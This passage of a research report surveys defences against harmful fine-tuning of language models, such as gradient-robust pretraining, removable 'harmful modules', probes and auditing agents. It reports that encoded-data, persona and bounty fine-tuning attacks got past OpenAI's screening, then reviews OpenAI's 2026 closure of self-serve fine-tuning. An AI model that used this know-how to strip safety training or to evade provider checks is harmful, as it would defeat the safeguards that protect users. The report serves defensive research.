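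Scale is also a problem, because a probe checks every request, while an auditor checks each fine-tuning job once. The probe's accuracy was at least 99.6% on models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, but a 0.4% error rate would still mean 4,000 errors per million requests. A provider would probably do better to count an account's flags over time than to act on each one.

### Changing the training itself

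A provider could instead try to make harmful training less effective, so that even a file that passes every screen does little damage. Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2026. All of them require control over the training, so outsiders can't test them on OpenAI's service.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, intervene twice. Before customers get access, the provider trains the model so that small changes to its weights hardly affect how readily it gives harmful answers. The method minimises

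L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ within a distance ρ of θ

where L_harm is the model's error on harmful examples (a low value means it imitates them well) and θ is its weights. If this difference is small, a harmful example exerts little pull at the start of training. Then, during the customer's job, the provider gives less weight to examples that appear harmful and more to the rest.

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) attach a removable module that makes the model comply with harmful requests, train the customer's changes in a separate module, and then remove the harmful one. They reason that a model that already complies has little left to learn from harmful examples. To check this, they measured how far each training example pushes the weights of Llama 3 8B along a direction associated with safety. In the ordinary model, both harmful and harmless examples pushed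 the weights away from safety. With the harmful module attached, the push was close to zero for both, while the model could still learn from the harmless examples. Finally, they add a safety module, adjusted to interfere as little as possible with what the customer taught the model.

If this holds up on larger models, it could help with the problem of ordinary data, which content screening cannot fix. It may do less against encoded data, because the harmful module has taught the model to comply in plain language and the model would still have a new code to learn.

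These defences, like the related *Safety Anchor* (2026), assume that the customer's file mixes ordinary and harmful examples. FAR AI's 2024 attacks fit that assumption well, but many of the attacks that Egler and colleagues reproduced contain no openly harmful text.

Such protection may also not last. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences that a developer applies before releasing a model. They built each into four open models, then kept training on harmful examples at three speeds. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than they began. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, they finished within 0.013 of the undefended model on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The one clear success was a defence that kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. Some of the other models lost much of their general ability as they became harmful. One of the six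 defences, Booster, closely resembles the first stage of *Antibody*. Nguyen and colleagues show that their method reduces to Booster if one of its settings stays constant.

The result applies less directly to a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit how long a job runs and keep intervening during it. *Antibody*'s second stage intervenes during training, so Zloczower and colleagues left that stage out of their study. But a provider that relied only on preparing the model in advance would need a firm limit on training, even though some honest customers have large datasets that need a lot of it.

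### Whether any provider uses these methods

No provider appears to have announced that it uses an auditing agent, a probe or one of the new training methods on customers' fine-tuning jobs. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, where Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (July 2025) wrote in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that they were using such agents to help audit frontier models like Claude. Those were the company's own models before or around release, and a company can tolerate far more false alarms on a handful of its own models than on thousands of customers' jobs.

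Anthropic also helped fund both Egler and colleagues' work and the study of probes, so it knows about the methods. It is unclear whether anyone applies them to Claude models that customers fine-tune through Amazon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) states only that safety mitigations "are in place" for fine-tuning Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models, and Claude through Amazon. In the same month, Murphy and colleagues reported that Google's service did not screen training data at all.

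The April 2026 retest is indirect evidence that OpenAI was not auditing every fine-tuning file and rejecting those it flagged. Five language models could recognise the persona and bounty attacks almost every time by reading the data, so a comparable audit should have caught both, yet OpenAI's service accepted them. OpenAI may have been auditing only a sample of jobs, or using the results to watch accounts instead of blocking files. It may also have tried such an audit and found that it rejected too many honest customers' files, when customers were already complaining that the existing filter rejected clean data.

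## OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, 2026 to 2027

OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service in May 2026, after expanding access to it over the previous two and a half years. The retest that Yoon and colleagues published in April 2026 will therefore probably be among the last done on that service.

### Who could fine-tune which model

| Date | What OpenAI opened | Reports around that time |
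|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, to developers generally | Qi and colleagues told OpenAI of their results, then published on 5 October |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, to selected users | Zhan and colleagues reported in November, and FAR AI published in December |
| 20 August 2024 | GPT-4o, to every paid tier | OpenAI had known of the encoded-data attack since March at the latest; FAR AI announced its GPT-4o attack on 30 October |
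| Between April and July 2025 | GPT-4.1, to ordinary customers | Kazdan and colleagues had reported their attack in January |

The last date is a range because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and Murphy and colleagues had fine-tuned it by July. OpenAI also opened two other models to fine-tuning: GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest in that family, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Customers trained o4-mini by reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI had run as a research programme since December 2024, according to The Decoder.

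None of these reports led OpenAI to admit fewer customers. Whatever OpenAI did in response, it did inside the service, through filters and tests.

The choice of models began to shrink before the official wind-down. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would be the only company offering GPT-4o fine-tuning from April. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, listed only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini as still trainable, so OpenAI had apparently stopped taking GPT-4o jobs by May. It seems never to have added the GPT-5 models to the public service.

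### The timetable

OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026 that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On 2 July it also stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers would be able to keep training until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models would run until OpenAI retired their base models.

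OpenAI has since moved the last cutoff from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026. Its deprecations page still gave the January date on 18 November, but *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December by the small trade blog Digital Matters, lists the December date and quotes OpenAI as "moving that cutoff up". It's unclear why, but one possible reason is that OpenAI announced in October that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each on 14 January 2027. A customer who trained a model on 6 January would have had eight days to use it, compared with thirty under the new cutoff.

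The October announcement also makes the promise about existing models much less useful to customers than it seemed in May. Fine-tuned versions shut down on the same day as their base models, and customers have no other OpenAI model to retrain on, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October, according to its *Deprecations*. By mid-January, OpenAI should therefore be running hardly any models that customers fine-tuned through the self-serve platform. There may be exceptions, because OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, though it doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned models.

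A fine-tuned model depends on its base model for a technical reason, at least on Microsoft's service. Microsoft trains by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the customised model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W. With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, for example, the correction has about 262,000 numbers and the original matrix about 67 million. The correction is cheap to store, but it is useless without W, so the provider has to keep the old base model running for as long as it serves any fine-tuned copy. OpenAI may well use a similar method. If it does, ending fine-tuning also removes one reason to keep old models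 on expensive hardware.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

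This is plausible, because customers had used fine-tuning largely for house styles and fixed formats, and a model that follows instructions well needs less training to produce them. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, gave a similar explanation from the customer's side. He said fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a leading model better context and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, thought the average engineer didn't want to fine-tune models, while a few specialised firms were training models more than ever.

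Still, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as recently as 2025, in a guide that compared an ordinary GPT model to "a store-bought suit" and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. The fall in demand was also partly OpenAI's own doing, since customers couldn't fine-tune its GPT-5 models. Microsoft said in its February announcement that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. That isn't many customers for a company of Microsoft's size, but they evidently found fine-tuning useful.

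Whether prompting is cheaper depends on the customer. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain job recommendations and cut its prompts by 80%, as OpenAI reported in April 2024, because the model no longer needed the instructions each time. Indeed went from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. Suppose another customer achieved the same reduction with GPT-4o. Let P be the length of the full prompt, c_f the price per token of the fine-tuned model and c_n the price of a newer model that needs the full prompt. Counting only the prompt, the newer model is cheaper if

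c_n · P < c_f · 0.2P, or c_n < 0.2 · c_f

OpenAI charged $3.75 per million prompt tokens for fine-tuned GPT-4o at its launch, so the newer model would have to cost less than $0.75. This comparison leaves out the price of the answers, any discount for repeated prompts, and the cost of training and preparing the data. For a customer with little traffic, training and data preparation can cost more than everything else combined. For a customer with millions of short requests, though, OpenAI's argument may fail. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends for all four retiring models, costs less per token than any of them, but according to Digital Matters it reasons by default, which can raise the bill and slow the answers.

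There is also a technical case against the decision. The blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) says that the big AI companies increasingly train models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. A model trained for one company's coding tool may be harder to use for anything else, which would give customers with unusual needs more reason to fine-tune. The post also gives the usual counterargument that the largest models keep improving at more things, so there is less need to adjust their weights.

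One developer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI closed the service to save money. Another thought OpenAI was short of computing power and might bring fine-tuning back once it had more. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither developer offered evidence.

### Whether safety played a part

OpenAI did not mention safety among its reasons for the closure, and there seems to be no evidence connecting it to any of the attacks. The timing is weak evidence of a connection because researchers had been publishing attacks on the service since 2023, so any closing date would have followed one of them fairly closely.

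The short notice in October may be a stronger hint of safety concerns, but cost would explain it just as well. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and didn't explain why. But it didn't invoke the exception, and the shutdown affects everyone who uses these models, including customers who never fine-tuned anything.

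OpenAI's staged closure also doesn't look like an emergency measure. Shutting out newcomers in May stopped attackers from opening new accounts, but every active customer could keep training for another seven months, including researchers, and possibly others, who had already shown they could get past the checks. A company worried mainly about misuse would more likely have stopped new training first. Abdullin called fine-tuning "risky" for vendors as well as users, but didn't specify the risks and doesn't speak for OpenAI. Safety may have been one of several considerations, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain what OpenAI did.

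### What closure stops, and where fine-tuning continues

From 15 December, nobody should be able to create a new fine-tuned model through OpenAI's self-serve platform. This prevents new attacks of every kind, including those that data moderation can't catch even in principle. Models that attackers have already trained will keep working until 14 January unless OpenAI finds and disables them.

The announcement covers only self-serve fine-tuning. In 2024 OpenAI began offering assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff work with a large customer. Over several weeks it helped the South Korean operator SK Telecom adapt GPT-4 for customer service in Korean, and the quality of the model's conversation summaries improved by 35%. It is unclear whether OpenAI still takes on such projects. An attacker would find them hard to exploit because they would have to explain the training data to OpenAI's engineers.

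Microsoft sells fine-tuning of the same models, which leaves a much larger gap. The table compares OpenAI's dates with those Microsoft announced in February 2026, which it may have changed since.

| Base model | Fine-tuned versions stop at OpenAI | Training ends at Microsoft | Fine-tuned versions stop at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | End of September 2026 at the earliest | 31 March 2027 |
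| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | When Microsoft retires the base model | One year after training ends |
| GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | When Microsoft retires the base model | One year after training ends |

For GPT-4o, Microsoft limited the extension to organisations that were already fine-tuning it by 31 March 2026. Davevoutila announced no such limit for GPT-4.1. Microsoft offers the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, on which Egler and colleagues ran the encoded-data and bounty attacks. Nobody appears to have published a test of those attacks against Microsoft's own checks. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could keep running at Microsoft well into 2027, possibly longer, after OpenAI has switched off its own copies.

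As of May 2026, customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to Sawers. FAR AI's jailbreak-tuning had worked on models from both developers a year earlier. OpenAI's decision doesn't change either service, though some of its former customers may move there. Others will probably turn to open models, which they can train on their own machines with low-rank adaptation or a similar method. In that case, no provider screens the training data or tests the finished model, so a business that accidentally weakens a model's refusals may never find out.

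### What customers and researchers lose

Many customers will lose little if OpenAI is right about its newer models. Those who lose most will be the ones who use fine-tuning for tasks that instructions don't cover well. One customer in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and wrote that prompts and retrieval (fetching relevant text for the model to read) can't produce a consistent personality. Accordance, which makes software for accountants, improved its results on tax and accounting tasks by 40% with reinforcement fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's forum announcement *Fine-tuning updates*. A newer model might match that without fine-tuning, but Accordance would have to test it. Customers in the wind-down thread also complained that they had wasted money on models that would soon stop working and that they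 were losing a way to experiment.

Safety researchers are losing the ability to check OpenAI's fixes. New groups have had no access since May. The July rule probably excluded some experienced groups too, because a team that finished its paper in 2025 had little reason to keep using its fine-tuned models every two months. After 15 December, no outside group will be able to run a disclosed attack on the self-serve service. If OpenAI did block the method that Yoon and colleagues saw OpenAI reject on GPT-4.1, nobody outside the company can now test how well the block works against variants.

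OpenAI is also retiring the fine-tuned models. Egler and colleagues' persona model ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was due to be retired in October, and their GPT-4.1 models will follow in January. Anyone who later builds a better auditing agent will be unable to test it on the same models and compare the scores. They could recreate the attacks on an open model, where access to the weights would also let them use probes. That is arguably better than OpenAI's service for studying how fine-tuning damages safety, but it can't measure what a commercial provider's filters catch.

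Researchers would have to go to Microsoft, Google or Amazon for that, and a file rejected by one of them would be evidence only about that company's checks. Researchers who found a flaw in GPT-4.1 on Azure would probably have to notify both OpenAI and Microsoft.
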